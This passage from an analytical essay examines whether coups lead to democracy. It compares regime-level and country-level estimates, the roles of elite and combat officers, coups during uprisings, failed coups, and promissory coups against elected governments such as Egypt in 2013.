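| Years | Regime | Recent coup (*C*) | Democratizes (*D*) | *C* minus the country's average | *C* minus the regime's average |
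|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 | +0.8 | 0 |

*C* averages 0.2 across the five years when the country is the unit. The country became democratic only in the year with a coup, so it counts as strong evidence that coups help. When the regime is the unit, *C* is always 0 under A and always 1 under B, so it doesn't vary within either regime and the method discards both.

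The coup window lasts three years, so a regime that begins with a coup and ends within that time has no years without a recent coup to compare against. A junta that keeps its promise and leaves quickly therefore has no effect on the regime comparison's estimate. Suppose instead that regime B had ruled for five years before holding its election. Only its first three years would count as years with a recent coup, so its democratization would fall in a year without one. Taken by itself, this slower junta would count as evidence that coups hinder democracy.

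Michael Miller made the central objection in a reanalysis later in 2016. He argued that the study's regime-case fixed effects removed most recent coups from the analysis and biased the estimate. When he instead compared each country with itself over time, coups after 1989 were positively associated with democratization. This was his only disagreement with the study about what follows coups, and he did not dispute that they often bring in new autocracies.

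In a 2017 reply, Derpanopoulos and his co-authors pointed out that the online appendix to their original article already contained the country comparison, with the same positive result. They agreed that their main method effectively removed short-lived regimes, and they listed 16 such regimes since 1990, eight of which democratized.

| What happened | Regimes in which every year counts as following a recent coup |
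|---|---|
| Democratized, after a coup against a dictatorship | Egypt 2011–12, Guinea-Bissau 2002–03, Haiti 1988–90, Niger 2010–11 |
| Democratized, after a coup against an elected government | Mali 2012–13, Sierra Leone 1997–98, Thailand 1991–92, Thailand 2006–07 |
| Did not democratize | Côte d'Ivoire 1999–2000, Egypt from 2013, Guinea 2008–10, Guinea-Bissau 2012–14, Mauritania 2005–07, Niger 1996–99, Niger 2009–10, Thailand from 2014 |

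They defended leaving these regimes out mainly by pointing to the second row. In Thailand in 1991 and 2006, for example, soldiers overthrew elected governments, and democracy returned within about a year each time. Each military regime existed only because a coup had ended a democracy, so it would be perverse to count the return of democracy as a benefit of the coup.

The defence does not apply to the four regimes in the first row. The authors themselves say these regimes account for the difference between the two estimates, whatever happened to their democracies later. They are the cases that supporters of the thesis have in mind, and the regime comparison excludes them only because their transitions were quick. But the country comparison, which includes them, also brings back Mali and Sierra Leone, because both countries had other autocratic years without a recent coup. Thailand is excluded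 from both comparisons, since all its autocratic years after 1989 followed a recent coup. A fairer test would keep the four regimes and leave out Mali and Sierra Leone.

Derpanopoulos and his co-authors had a better argument for comparing regimes. A country comparison assumes that every regime in a country has the same baseline chance of democratizing. In the imaginary country, regime A might be an entrenched one-man dictatorship and regime B a weak junta that would have had to hold elections however it had come to power. The country comparison would attribute the whole difference between them to the coup. The regime comparison avoids this by giving each regime its own baseline. But if regime B exists only because of the coup, its weakness may be one of the ways the coup helped, and a separate baseline would hide that effect.

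Neither estimate settles the dispute. The regime comparison is a poor test of Varol's kind of coup because it excludes most of the quick handovers that would support his thesis. The country comparison can include them, but it cannot separate the effect of the coup from other differences between the old regime and the new one. The most reasonable reading of the two together is that coups after 1989 had a positive but uncertain effect on the chance of democracy.

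Even the list of successes is open to question. The table classifies Mauritania's junta of 2005 to 2007 as one that did not democratize, although it handed power to an elected president, whom soldiers overthrew the following year. Egypt's elected president also lasted about a year, and treating Mauritania the same way as Egypt would raise the number of pivotal cases from four to five.

The finding on new autocracies is more robust. Regime-case fixed effects exclude evidence here too, including 10 of the 20 changes from one autocracy to another that followed a recent coup after 1989. But the effect was still significant in the regime comparison, and it also appeared in the country comparison.

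### Repression after coups

A coup can also change how a government treats people without changing the type of regime. To measure this, Derpanopoulos and his co-authors compared repression in the year before and the year after each coup between 1950 and 2010. They used yearly estimates of repression that adjust for human rights monitors becoming stricter over time.

Repression rose after coups that set up a new dictatorship. It fell after coups that led to democracy, most clearly after the Cold War. Failed coups and coups that only changed the leader made no detectable difference. These findings compare each country with itself, so the rise can't be explained by coups happening in countries that were already repressive.

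Guinea shows how judging a coup by its first weeks can miss the worst of the repression that follows. When Captain Camara took power in December 2008, a day after the death of the longtime dictator Lansana Conté, many Guineans hoped for relief from repression. Over the following months, reports emerged of arbitrary arrests, restrictions on political rights and crimes organised by the military. The massacre of protesters came in September 2009, nine months after the coup.

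The yearly results are less useful to someone deciding whether to support a coup, because the study groups coups by how they turned out. Nobody in Conakry in December 2008 could know which group Guinea would fall into. The average change across all coups, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, would help, but the study does not report it.

Derpanopoulos and his co-authors also counted civilians killed by the state or its supporters in the 12 months before and after each of the 49 coup attempts since 1990. Killings increased greatly after some of the seven coups that led to a new autocracy and after several of the 30 failed attempts. According to Good Authority, deaths fell after only one of the 49 attempts, a failed coup.

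That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because all seven coups that led to democracy had zero deaths both before and after, so the count could not have fallen. The median change was also zero for every group except the five coups that only changed the leader, and one extreme case dominated that group's figures. The authors acknowledge that they cannot be statistically confident that killings rise, yet they also write that most coups are followed by greater repression. Neither their death counts nor their yearly estimates support that statement, since the yearly estimates show a clear rise only after coups that set up new dictatorships. The death counts do show that a few coups were followed by a great deal of killing, a risk that the medians do not reflect.

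### Newer estimates

The most useful recent estimate comes from Dahl and Gleditsch, whose 2023 article covers 1950 to 2019. They measured every change in the Polity score, up or down, instead of only those that crossed a threshold. They also used the exact dates of coups and reforms. When a coup came after a reform in the same year, they counted the coup in the following year so that the earlier change would not be attributed to it.

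Across all countries, the Polity score changed in 25 percent of the years during or shortly after a coup, but in only 6 percent of other years. After coups, improvements and declines were about equally common, so each occurred in around 12 or 13 percent of years. In other years, improvements were about twice as common as declines, at around 4 percent and 2 percent. Improvements were therefore about three times as frequent after coups, and declines about six times as frequent. The changes after coups also tended to be larger.

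These are raw rates that include coups against democracies. For non-democracies alone, Dahl and Gleditsch compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, economic growth, armed conflict and how democratic the neighbours were. On average, a coup attempt lowered the Polity score by 0.2 points in the first year and by less each year after that. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is more informative than the non-significant result of 2016 because it is based on many more changes. The upper end of its margin of error is an average gain of less than a tenth of a point in the first year, which is close to nothing on a scale with 21 levels.

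The result helps to reconcile the two teams' findings. Thyne and Powell looked for countries that crossed into democracy and found more after coups. Derpanopoulos and his co-authors looked for new dictatorships and also found more. Both findings can hold if coups make large changes in both directions more likely. The average change is then near zero because the gains and losses cancel out. Someone who cares only about the chance of full democracy could still see a coup as an improvement on a stable dictatorship, but anyone who also cares about how bad a dictatorship can get would have to weigh the larger risk of decline.

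A doctoral thesis that compares coups with self-coups reports a more hopeful pattern. In its models, a coup lowers the Polity score by 1.4 to 2.2 points in the year it happens, but is associated with a gain of 1.2 to 1.7 points on a three-year measure. However, the sample mixes democracies with dictatorships. If soldiers overthrow an elected government and voters restore it two years later, the score falls and then rises, but the country may be no better off than before. Derpanopoulos and his co-authors excluded such coups for this reason. Because the thesis includes them, it provides little evidence about coups against dictators.

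Neither newer study strengthens the claim that coups in general promote democracy, but Dahl and Gleditsch's work makes it harder to treat all coups as one kind of event. An average effect near zero could result from some coups reliably helping democracy and others reliably harming it. Recent studies have therefore divided coups by their circumstances, such as whether crowds were already in the streets or, as Albrecht and colleagues do, whether the plotters came from inside or outside the ruling elite.

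The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Thyne and Powell accept that a coup against a dictator is less likely than not to lead to democracy, and Miller did not challenge the finding about new autocracies. Derpanopoulos and his co-authors accept that coups since 1989 are positively associated with democratization when countries are the unit of comparison. They also warned in 2017 that every estimate for these years, including their own, depends on a handful of transitions, and that a few more coups could change the result.

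## Which coups are followed by democracy: leaders, crowds and failure

Coups differ in who leads them, whether crowds are already in the streets, and whether the attempt succeeds.

These factors can overlap, as they did in Burkina Faso. In October 2014, mass protests began when President Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for almost three decades, tried to abolish the limit on his terms. He resigned, and Isaac Zida, the deputy commander of the presidential guard, pushed aside the army's leaders and took power. Zida then became prime minister under a civilian interim president. Powell and colleagues recount that General Gilbert Diendéré, a Compaoré loyalist, arrested Zida and the interim president in September 2015, shortly before the planned elections, but gave up within a week. Voters chose a new president that November. The transition involved mass protests, a coup led by an outsider and a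 second coup that failed, so this one case cannot show which of them mattered.

### Officers inside and outside the elite

Albrecht and colleagues sort coups by whether the leaders already had a share of political power. They count defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the main branches of the armed forces and members of a ruling junta as elite officers, and everyone else in uniform as combat officers. Most combat officers are of low or middle rank, but rank does not determine the category. Colonel Nasser led the Egyptian coup of 1952 from outside the elite, so it was a combat officer coup even though a general, Naguib, took part. Nasser was still a colonel when he moved against Naguib in 1954, but this was an elite officer coup because he sat on the ruling junta.

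They argue that combat officers are outsiders who have more in common with ordinary citizens than politically powerful generals do, and who can take power only by breaking up the ruling coalition. This creates a long period of uncertainty, which can end in democracy even if the officers are not democrats. Elite officers already belong to the coalition. They stage coups to remove rivals, as Hafez al-Assad did in Syria in 1970, or to block reforms that threaten them, and a democratic transition would serve neither purpose.

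Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, compared with 29 percent for combat officers. Elite officers made only 191 of the 477 attempts but carried out 146 of the 229 successful coups. A general can sound out other commanders and make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. Junior officers find this harder and depend more on surprise.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the link with democracy using 4,009 yearly observations of autocracies, looking for coups in the same year or the two years before. In their model, a coefficient of zero means no association, and a positive coefficient can be converted into the number by which the odds of democracy are multiplied. The standard error, in brackets below, measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. Researchers usually call a coefficient significant if it is at least about twice its standard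 error.

| Outcome | Combat officer coups | Elite officer coups |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, all attempts | 0.800 (0.332), odds × 2.2 | 0.495 (0.366), odds × 1.6 |
| Democracy, successful coups only | 1.339 (0.421), odds × 3.8 | 0.563 (0.398), odds × 1.8 |
| New autocracy, all attempts | 2.063 (0.297), odds × 7.9 | 2.590 (0.317), odds × 13 |
| New autocracy, successful coups only | 3.913 (0.439), odds × 50 | 3.820 (0.421), odds × 46 |

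Albrecht and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the democratizing effect of coups is "exclusively due to combat officer coups". The coefficient for combat officer coups is significant and the one for elite officer coups is not, but this does not show that the two effects differ. The gap between the coefficients is 0.305. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.332² + 0.366², or about 0.49. If the two kinds of coup had identical effects, a gap at least this large would still appear more than half the time. For successful coups alone, the gap is 0.776 with a standard error of about 0.58, which is more suggestive but still well within what chance could produce.

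They also reran the models from both sides of the fixed-effects dispute and found the same pattern each time. This makes it less likely that a single modelling choice produced the result. However, the reruns draw on many of the same coups and transitions, so the small number of transitions remains a limitation.

Coups by elite officers and coups by combat officers are both linked far more strongly to adverse regime change than to democracy. This is partly because the data count a junta as a new regime even if it soon hands over power, as in Niger in 2010. But successful coups by elite officers also raise the odds of one autocratic regime replacing another about as much as those by combat officers do. This counts against the theory that elite officers only rearrange the ruling coalition, because if they did, their coups would seldom have this effect.

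Individual cases are mixed too. Portugal's captains were combat officers, but so were Nasser and his colleagues, whose coup did not lead to democracy. Elite officers carried out the 1999 coup in Niger, which did lead to elections. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre also find that the prospects for democratization differ between coups by senior, middle-ranking and junior officers. This supports the idea that leadership matters, although rank is not the same as membership of the elite.

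### Coups during mass uprisings

Varol's criteria treat popular opposition to the ruler as a good sign. In *Revolutions and the Military*, Koehler and Albrecht (2019) studied coups during mass protests and came to a pessimistic conclusion. They use the term "endgame coup" for a coup staged during a mass uprising that threatens an authoritarian regime's survival.

Koehler and Albrecht looked for uprisings between 1945 and 2014 that met four conditions. More than 50,000 people, or 3 percent of the population, took part. The protests lasted at least a week, unless the ruler resigned or crushed them sooner. The protesters came from more than one social group, and their target was the ruler of a nondemocratic state. They found 77 such uprisings. Soldiers attempted coups during 22 of them, and all 22 succeeded.

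Elite officers led 18 of the 22 coups. The rulers they removed had been in office for an average of 10.5 years, compared with 5.2 years for the targets of other coups, so these rulers had had time to protect themselves against plots. Koehler and Albrecht argue that only the top commanders, who often meet continuously during such a crisis, can coordinate quickly enough to overcome these protections. Top commanders also have the most to lose if the crowd brings down the whole regime, so they remove the ruler to try to save the rest of it. Koehler and Albrecht think Egypt's generals did this in 2011.

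This is awkward for Varol because his criteria, including his preference for conscript armies, describe the typical endgame coup fairly well. Conscript forces carried out about 71 percent of endgame coups, compared with 52 percent of other coups. Two of his three main cases, Turkey in 1960 and Egypt in 2011, are on the list of endgame coups.

The combination of a crowd in the streets and a coup led by outsiders looks best in theory, but it occurred only in Turkey in 1960, Ethiopia in 1974, El Salvador in 1979 and Burkina Faso in 2014. Turkey and Burkina Faso held elections within a year and a half. Ethiopia's officers set up a dictatorship that lasted until 1991, and El Salvador descended into civil war.

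Koehler and Albrecht first compared what happened after rulers lost power irregularly. The Polity score later fell by three points or more after 7 of 17 endgame coups (41 percent) and 53 of 155 other coups (34 percent), a difference of about one case among the 17. With control variables, the risk was about 2.5 times as high after an endgame coup, but this was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. They also report that serious political instability was six times as likely after an endgame coup, but only four endgame coups ended in instability.

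Their other test is more informative. They took Thyne and Powell's model of whether a dictatorship reaches a Polity score of 6, and added one variable for a recent uprising and another for a recent endgame coup. The coefficients are 0.716 for a successful coup, 2.148 for an uprising and −2.106 for an endgame coup. An endgame coup is also a coup and happens during an uprising, so its total is

0.716 + 2.148 − 2.106 = 0.758.

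Koehler and Albrecht read the negative coefficient as evidence that endgame coups are less likely to lead to democracy than regular coups. The total for an endgame coup does not support this, because it is almost the same as the 0.716 for a regular coup. Some of the 22 coups are missing from the list that the model uses for coups in general, and for those the total is only about 0.04, which would fit their reading better. Both totals are far below the 2.148 for an uprising without a coup, so an uprising is much less likely to end in democracy if soldiers take power during it.

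### When protest appears to help

Dahl and Gleditsch expected protest to make a coup more likely to lead to democracy. A coup attempt shows that a regime is divided, and a leader who cannot rely on his soldiers takes a greater risk if he orders them to fire on a crowd. He may offer reforms to win support outside the army. Without protests, he has more reason to concentrate on controlling other officers.

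They point to Zimbabwe in 2017, where the army encouraged people to demonstrate against Robert Mugabe after initially failing to make him resign. In their view, a government that has allowed such protests once finds it harder to stop later ones. The example is not encouraging, since the ruling party stayed in power under a new president.

Dahl and Gleditsch took their data on nonviolent campaigns for regime change from NAVCO, a dataset of mass movements with more than 1,000 participants. They assumed that the influence of a coup or a protest halves every two years, so its weight after *t* years is 2<sup>−t/2</sup>. An event counts fully in its own year and at 71 percent a year later. The outcome is again the yearly change in the Polity score.

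The combined effect again requires some addition. In the sample of non-democracies, the coefficient is 1.089 for protest, −1.005 for a successful coup, and 1.606 for the two together. A successful coup during a protest therefore has a predicted effect of

1.089 − 1.005 + 1.606 = 1.69 points

in the first year. The same calculation for a failed coup gives 1.089 − 0.031 + 1.212 = 2.27. The table sets these totals beside those from the other study. Each figure compares a situation with one in which there was neither a recent coup nor a recent uprising.

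| Situation | Odds of reaching democracy (Koehler and Albrecht) | Polity change, non-democracies (Dahl and Gleditsch) | Polity change, all regimes (Dahl and Gleditsch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coup alone | × 2.0 | −1.01 | −1.23 |
| Failed coup alone | Not estimated | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Uprising or protest alone | × 8.6 | +1.09 | +1.10 |
| With a successful coup | × 2.1 | +1.69 | +0.14 |
| With a failed coup | No cases | +2.27 | +2.24 |

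Dahl and Gleditsch estimate that, over several years, the democracy score falls by a total of about 2 points after a successful coup without protest and rises by a total of about 6 points after a failed coup with protest. When they looked separately at the years after the Cold War, successful coups without protest still lowered the score, so they found no evidence that coups in general had begun to promote democracy.

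### Why the two studies disagree

One study finds that a coup during an uprising makes democracy less likely than the uprising alone would have, while the other finds that it adds to the gains. Some of this conflict comes from mixing successful and failed coup attempts. All the coups in Koehler and Albrecht's study succeeded, so their result should be compared with the other study's figure for successful coups with protest. Among non-democracies, that figure is 0.60 points higher than the one for protest alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance, judging by the published test statistics. In the sample of all regimes, it is 0.96 points lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

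The two samples probably differ because the larger one includes coups against democracies, which tend to lower the score a lot. At least six of the 22 coups on Koehler and Albrecht's list also removed governments that had taken office through contested elections, in Turkey in 1960, 1971 and 1980, Thailand in 1976 and 2006, and Egypt in 2013. These cases provide little evidence about what happens when soldiers and crowds bring down a dictator.

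The studies also count different uprisings. A threshold of 1,000 participants includes many movements that a threshold of 50,000 would exclude, and Dahl and Gleditsch have 93 instances of a coup with a protest movement in the same or the previous year. But their source, NAVCO, omits some of the larger uprisings. Six of the 22 endgame coups, including all three in Turkey, took place during uprisings missing from the version of NAVCO that Koehler and Albrecht checked.

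They also disagree about some of the coups. The Venezuelan dictator Marcos Pérez Jiménez fell in 1958 during mass protests, and the country became a democracy that year. Koehler and Albrecht count his removal as a successful coup. Powell and colleagues write that protests drove him out, and Powell and Thyne's list, which Dahl and Gleditsch use, includes only failed coups in Venezuela for that period. This transition may therefore count in favour of successful coups in one analysis and of failed coups in the other.

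The two studies could get different results even from identical cases, because Dahl and Gleditsch count gains that stop short of a Polity score of 6 and Koehler and Albrecht do not. This difference also helps to explain why an ordinary successful coup doubles the odds of democracy in one column and lowers the average score in the others. Koehler and Albrecht's model also gives an event full weight for three years and none afterwards, while Dahl and Gleditsch's lets the effect fade gradually.

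It is unclear whether these differences are enough to explain the conflicting results. In Koehler and Albrecht's model, a coup cuts the odds of democracy after an uprising by about three-quarters, a large effect to attribute to definitions. Neither pair reran their model on the other's cases. Dahl and Gleditsch's result is also less secure for successful coups. When they left out one country at a time, the extra gain from combining protest with a coup held up for all attempts together, but not consistently when successful and failed attempts were analysed separately.

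Neither comparison isolates the effect of a coup. Soldiers may step in when a crowd is too weak to remove the ruler alone. They may also step in when the ruler is about to fall, and so prevent the opposition from taking over. A coup would help democracy in the first case and harm it in the second, but both would appear in the data as a coup during an uprising.

### What the crowd wants, and when it gathers

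In most of Dahl and Gleditsch's cases, protest came before the coup. In Portugal, which they use to illustrate their argument, the crowds came out after the coup had begun. They found only three cases in which a movement emerged after a coup in the same calendar year without earlier mobilization. In their theory, the order should not matter, because a leader has the same reason to offer reforms whenever the crowd appears. Their results changed little whether they excluded the cases where protest came first or those where the coup came first.

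A crowd puts pressure on a junta only if its members are willing to turn against the soldiers. In West Africa, according to the Journal of Democracy, protest can help civil society demand a transition and make coup leaders feel too vulnerable to refuse one. But some crowds come out to support the soldiers. According to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*, a coalition called M62 rallied its members in the streets of Niger in July 2023 to back the coup against President Mohamed Bazoum. M62's supporters outnumbered the earlier protesters who had called for his return. A large crowd on the day of a coup is therefore a poor sign that democracy will follow, unless the crowd is also demanding elections.

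Protest may also be less effective than it used to be. Dahl et al. (2026), in *Only a moment in time*, find that mass mobilization made transitions to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the 2010s. If they are right, the figure of 1.09 points for protest alone, which is an average over 1950 to 2019, overstates what protest can achieve today, with or without a coup.

### What a failed coup changes

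The largest gains in the table come from failed coups, which fits Thyne and Powell's original idea that rulers treat a coup attempt as a warning to reform. Powell and colleagues propose instead that a failed coup exposes the ruler's opponents and gives him an excuse to remove them, including those who had no part in the plot. He can then continue on whatever course he had already chosen, with less resistance.

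A failed coup may leave a country on a course that was already democratic. In Mali, soldiers under Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew a dictator in March 1991 and began preparing elections. In July the interior minister, Lamine Diabira, led an attempt to seize power. According to Touré, the plotters opposed the plan to hand power to civilians. The attempt failed, and an elected president took office in June 1992. In Burkina Faso, the failure of Diendéré's 2015 coup allowed parliament to dissolve the presidential guard regiment that had carried it out. In both countries, the decision to hold elections came before the failed coup, so the coup's failure cannot have caused that decision but may have helped to protect it.

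Kenya, by contrast, moved further from democracy after a failed coup in 1982. In June of that year President Daniel arap Moi's government made the country a one-party state by law. On 1 August junior members of the air force seized the national broadcaster and announced that they had overthrown him, but loyal troops defeated them within a day. Moi then detained opposition leaders, replaced the heads of the air force and the police, and forced out Charles Njonjo, a former ally with his own power base. He called an early election in 1983, but used it to remove Njonjo's supporters from parliament. Researchers who count every election after a coup as a step towards democracy would therefore misclassify this one.

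Zambia is the best case for Thyne and Powell's idea. In June 1990, after riots over food prices, President Kenneth Kaunda announced a referendum on whether to keep the one-party state. Soldiers then declared on the radio that they had overthrown him, and people celebrated in the streets before the coup collapsed. Kaunda later allowed a multiparty election without holding the referendum, and lost. The coup attempt may well have pushed him further than he had intended, although the protests had already won the promise of a referendum.

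Cases like Zambia are rare. Of the 13 transitions after failed coups in Thyne and Powell's data, six also followed a successful coup. In five of the other seven, the ruler had lost power in some other way, as when assassins killed Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic. That leaves Zambia and Madagascar. In Madagascar, the government had already scheduled elections. Later reports identified the plotters as followers of a radical preacher, not soldiers, so by the usual definition this was probably not a coup attempt.

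This history casts doubt on the 2.27-point estimate for protest with a failed coup. Dahl and Gleditsch's exact dates show when the Polity score changed, but not when the transition began. In Burkina Faso, protests took place in 2014, Diendéré's coup failed in September 2015, and the score rose from 0 to 6 after the election that November. This order fits their theory, but Diendéré was trying to stop a transition already under way. If many of the failed coups in their data were like his, the estimate mostly reflects transitions that continued despite a coup attempt.

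Other evidence suggests that dictators usually gain power from surviving a coup. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, studied 139 failed coups using a 0-to-1 index of a ruler's personal control over the security forces, senior appointments and the ruling party. The index rose by an average of 0.06 in a year with a failed coup and by 0.009 in a year without any attempt. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no such effect, which suggests that the threat has to come from inside the regime. The increase was clearest in the first three years after a failed coup and weaker over the long run.

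Timoneda and colleagues describe how this happened in Libya. By 1974 Muammar Gaddafi had given up his administrative posts, and his power seemed to be declining. After other members of the ruling council tried to overthrow him in 1975, he cut the council from twelve members to five, and abolished it two years later. He also began filling sensitive army posts with members of his own tribe. This does not fit Powell and colleagues' account very well, because the failed coup seems to have reversed Libya's direction. Their claim is also hard to test, since a ruler's existing course is often clear only in hindsight.

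Dahl and Gleditsch's estimate for failed coups without protest is close to zero. This is compatible with the finding about personal power, because a dictator can put relatives in charge of the army without changing the formal institutions that the Polity score measures. A ruler may therefore become much harder to remove after a failed coup even if the score stays the same.

The risk is greatest for coups by combat officers, which have the stronger statistical link with democracy but fail 71 percent of the time. Someone who supports one for the sake of democracy will probably end up with the same ruler, who will then know who many of his opponents are.

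## Coups against elected governments in the name of democracy

Soldiers also overthrow elected governments, and since the end of the Cold War they have usually said they were doing it for democracy. The return of elections after such a coup can look like progress even when it only partly restores the democracy that the coup ended. Suppose a country has a Polity score of 8, a coup lowers it to −3, and an election two years later raises it to 7. A study that starts with the junta would record a transition to democracy and a gain of ten points, although the country is one point below where it was before the coup and has lost two years of elected government.

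Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) shows that toppled democracies now spend much less time under autocracy than in earlier decades.

This is why Derpanopoulos and his co-authors excluded coups against elected governments from their counts. Thyne and Powell studied only dictatorships, which is a weaker safeguard because a junta that has overthrown a democracy is itself a dictatorship, and its departure can still be counted as democratization after a coup. Goemans and Marinov counted elections after both kinds of coup, so their totals include some recoveries of democracy. Bermeo addresses the problem more directly by comparing the country after the coup with the same country before it.

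### Promissory coups

Bermeo uses the term *promissory coup* for a coup that removes an elected government, claims to defend democracy and promises elections. She and her assistants collected the statements that plotters issued after successful coups in democracies, which she defines as countries with a Polity score of at least 6. About a third of the statements before 1990 promised a return to democracy, compared with 85 percent afterwards. Earlier plotters often gave their reasons for the coup without saying what would follow, as in Chile in 1973, or announced a revolution under army rule, as in Burma in 1962.

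Bermeo thinks plotters now promise elections largely to avoid or soften aid sanctions.

She counts twelve successful promissory coups between 1990 and 2012.

| What followed | Coups |
|---|---|
| A foreign intervention restored the elected president | Haiti 1991 |
| The coup's leaders or their preferred candidates won the next accepted election | Gambia 1994, Fiji 2000, Fiji 2006, Honduras 2009, Madagascar 2009, Mali 2012 |
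| Opponents of the coup won an election | Lesotho 1994, Niger 1996, Pakistan 1999, Thailand 2006, Guinea-Bissau 2012 |

Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016) classifies the 2000 coup in Fiji as non-promissory, which would leave eleven cases, but this barely affects the result.

The plotters had promised a better democracy. Elections eventually took place after eleven of the twelve coups, but Bermeo finds a substantial improvement in political and civil rights only in Lesotho. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, moved Lesotho from "Partly Free" to "Free" in 2003, nine years after the coup, so the change is weak evidence that the coup helped. Among the countries where the coup's side won, Bermeo thought it too early to judge Fiji, whose new government was elected in 2014. None of the others had regained its earlier level of freedom by the time she wrote.

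Elections were sometimes slow to follow. In Gambia, Yahya Jammeh held sham elections in 1996 and 1997 before winning one in 2001 that European and Commonwealth observers accepted. Frank Bainimarama ruled Fiji by decree for more than seven years before holding an election, in which he won 59 percent of the vote. Within about fifteen months, Thailand's officers held the elections they had promised and let allies of the ousted prime minister return to power. The army seized power again in 2014, this time without promising elections.

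Twelve cases is a small sample, and comparing a country with its past cannot show what would have happened without the coup. A country that is slightly less free after a coup might have been worse off under the elected leader. But the data do show that a promise of elections barely helps predict a coup's outcome, since nearly all recent plotters make one.

### Why plotters who remove elected leaders hold fewer elections

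In *How to sell a coup*, Grewal and Kureshi (2018) argue that coup leaders who oust elected governments are less likely to hold elections than other coup leaders, except when they have ties to American military aid. Their argument starts from the idea that a coup leader has to justify both his rule and how he obtained it. They studied military coup regimes between 1946 and 2014, with case studies of Nigeria in 1983 and Egypt in 2013.

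For officers who overthrow an elected government, holding an election probably conflicts with justifying the coup, even though they might seem to need an election most. An officer who has removed a dictator can hold an election to show that he acted for the people. But one who has removed an elected president has rejected the voters' choice, and calling an election would mean accepting the authority of the procedure he overrode. He might also lose to the party he overthrew.

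Bermeo's count of eleven elections after twelve coups does not contradict this. Grewal and Kureshi's data include more than forty years of the Cold War, when most plotters against democracies made no promises, and their study compares these plotters with those who removed dictators. The exception for American military aid fits the idea that recent plotters hold elections partly for a foreign audience.

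### Egypt from July 2013

At the end of June 2013, a year after Mohamed Morsi took office, huge crowds demanded an early presidential election. On 3 July the army, under the defence minister, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, removed Morsi and installed a judge, Adly Mansour, as interim president. Within days the new government announced a timetable for returning to elected rule. Bermeo does not strictly count this as a promissory coup, because she does not consider Egypt under Morsi a democracy, but the officers presented it the same way.

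Many observers were hopeful. Richard Haass, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on the day of the coup that Egypt's soldiers "wisely show little appetite for rule" (quoted in Meyersson's *Political Man on Horseback*, 2016). Two days later, Washington Monthly's *How Often Do Coups Lead to Elections* (2013) cited Marinov and Goemans's finding that competitive elections have followed most coups since the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation's *Coups, Democracy and Other Questions in Egypt* used Portugal in 1974 as evidence that a coup need not be anti-democratic. But Portugal's officers had overthrown a dictatorship, while Egypt's had overthrown an elected president. Neither the Portuguese case nor a finding that combined both kinds of coup was a good basis for a forecast.

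The army's supporters had some grounds for their view of Morsi. In November 2012 he had issued a decree that put his decisions beyond the reach of the courts, though he withdrew it about two weeks later, after protests. The Muslim Brotherhood disputed that the army had simply responded to protesters when it removed him. According to the Middle East Institute's *US Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster*, the Brotherhood held that the army had planned his removal for months with Mubarak loyalists, liberal politicians and the Tamarod protest movement.

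Human Rights Watch's *All According to Plan* (2014) uses interviews with more than 200 witnesses, video and site visits to document the killings that began almost immediately after the coup. On 5 July soldiers shot dead at least five protesters outside the Republican Guard headquarters in Cairo, where people believed the army was holding Morsi. Three days later army units killed 61 people at a sit-in there, according to the official count. Later that month, al-Sisi asked Egyptians to demonstrate to give the government a "mandate to fight terrorism". Thousands did, and within hours police and armed men in plain clothes began attacking a Brotherhood march, killing 95 people.

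On 14 August police and soldiers cleared the main pro-Morsi sit-in, in Cairo's Rab'a Square, over about twelve hours. They used snipers, bulldozers and armoured vehicles, and for most of the day left people no safe way out. Human Rights Watch documented 817 deaths and thinks the true number was probably above 1,000. The official forensic authority counted 627. The health ministry counted 87 dead at a smaller sit-in cleared the same day. Some protesters were armed, and eight police officers died at Rab'a, but the interior minister said his forces had found only 15 guns there.

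The government had expected even more deaths. Nine days earlier, interior ministry officials had told human rights groups that as many as 3,500 people might die. The National Defence Council, which Mansour chaired, had already approved the plan. Having a civilian judge as head of state had reassured observers like Haass, but it did not restrain the army.

Foreign pressure also did little, since the Gulf states were offering money and the US government declined to decide whether a coup had taken place. According to Good Authority, al-Sisi won a presidential election with 97 percent of the vote less than a year after Morsi's removal, and no major opposition party took part. Egypt therefore fits Grewal and Kureshi's exception, since its army received American aid and an election followed, although al-Sisi could not have lost that election.

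Honduras in 2009 had a much milder outcome, and civilian rule returned quickly. The Supreme Court sided with the soldiers who expelled President Zelaya, and an election took place five months later. Zelaya called for a boycott and the candidate allied with him withdrew, yet Bermeo reports that turnout was only 5.4 percentage points lower than in 2005. The winner came from the National Party, which had been a major part of the coup coalition. Zelaya's opponents had accused him of wanting to stay in office beyond his single term, and the coup's supporters said they were defending that limit. But in 2015 the Supreme Court lifted the ban on re-election, and a National Party president used the ruling to win a disputed second term in 2017.

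### Coups against populist governments

Baykan, Gürsoy and Ostiguy (2021), in *Anti-populist Coups d'État in the 21st Century*, examined whether a coup can remove a populist movement from politics. They define populists as leaders who mobilize poorer and less educated citizens against an elite through a strong personal bond with those citizens. They compared a list of coups with a list of populist governments and found 17 matches, but 13 were only plots or allegations. They also left out Thailand's 2014 coup because the country had not yet held a free and fair election that could show whether the movement had survived. The remaining cases are Venezuela in 2002, Thailand in 2006 and Turkey in 2016.

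In Venezuela, senior officers arrested President Hugo Chávez after a day of protest in which 18 people died. The new government called the takeover a "constitutional rebellion" and dismantled the country's institutions. Crowds from Caracas's poor districts surrounded the palace, the army split, and Chávez returned to power within 48 hours. He won a referendum in 2004 with 59 percent of the vote and re-election in 2006 with 63 percent.

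In Thailand the coup succeeded, and the officers dissolved the party of Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra and rewrote the constitution. Successor parties won the elections that followed, including one in 2011 that made his sister prime minister.

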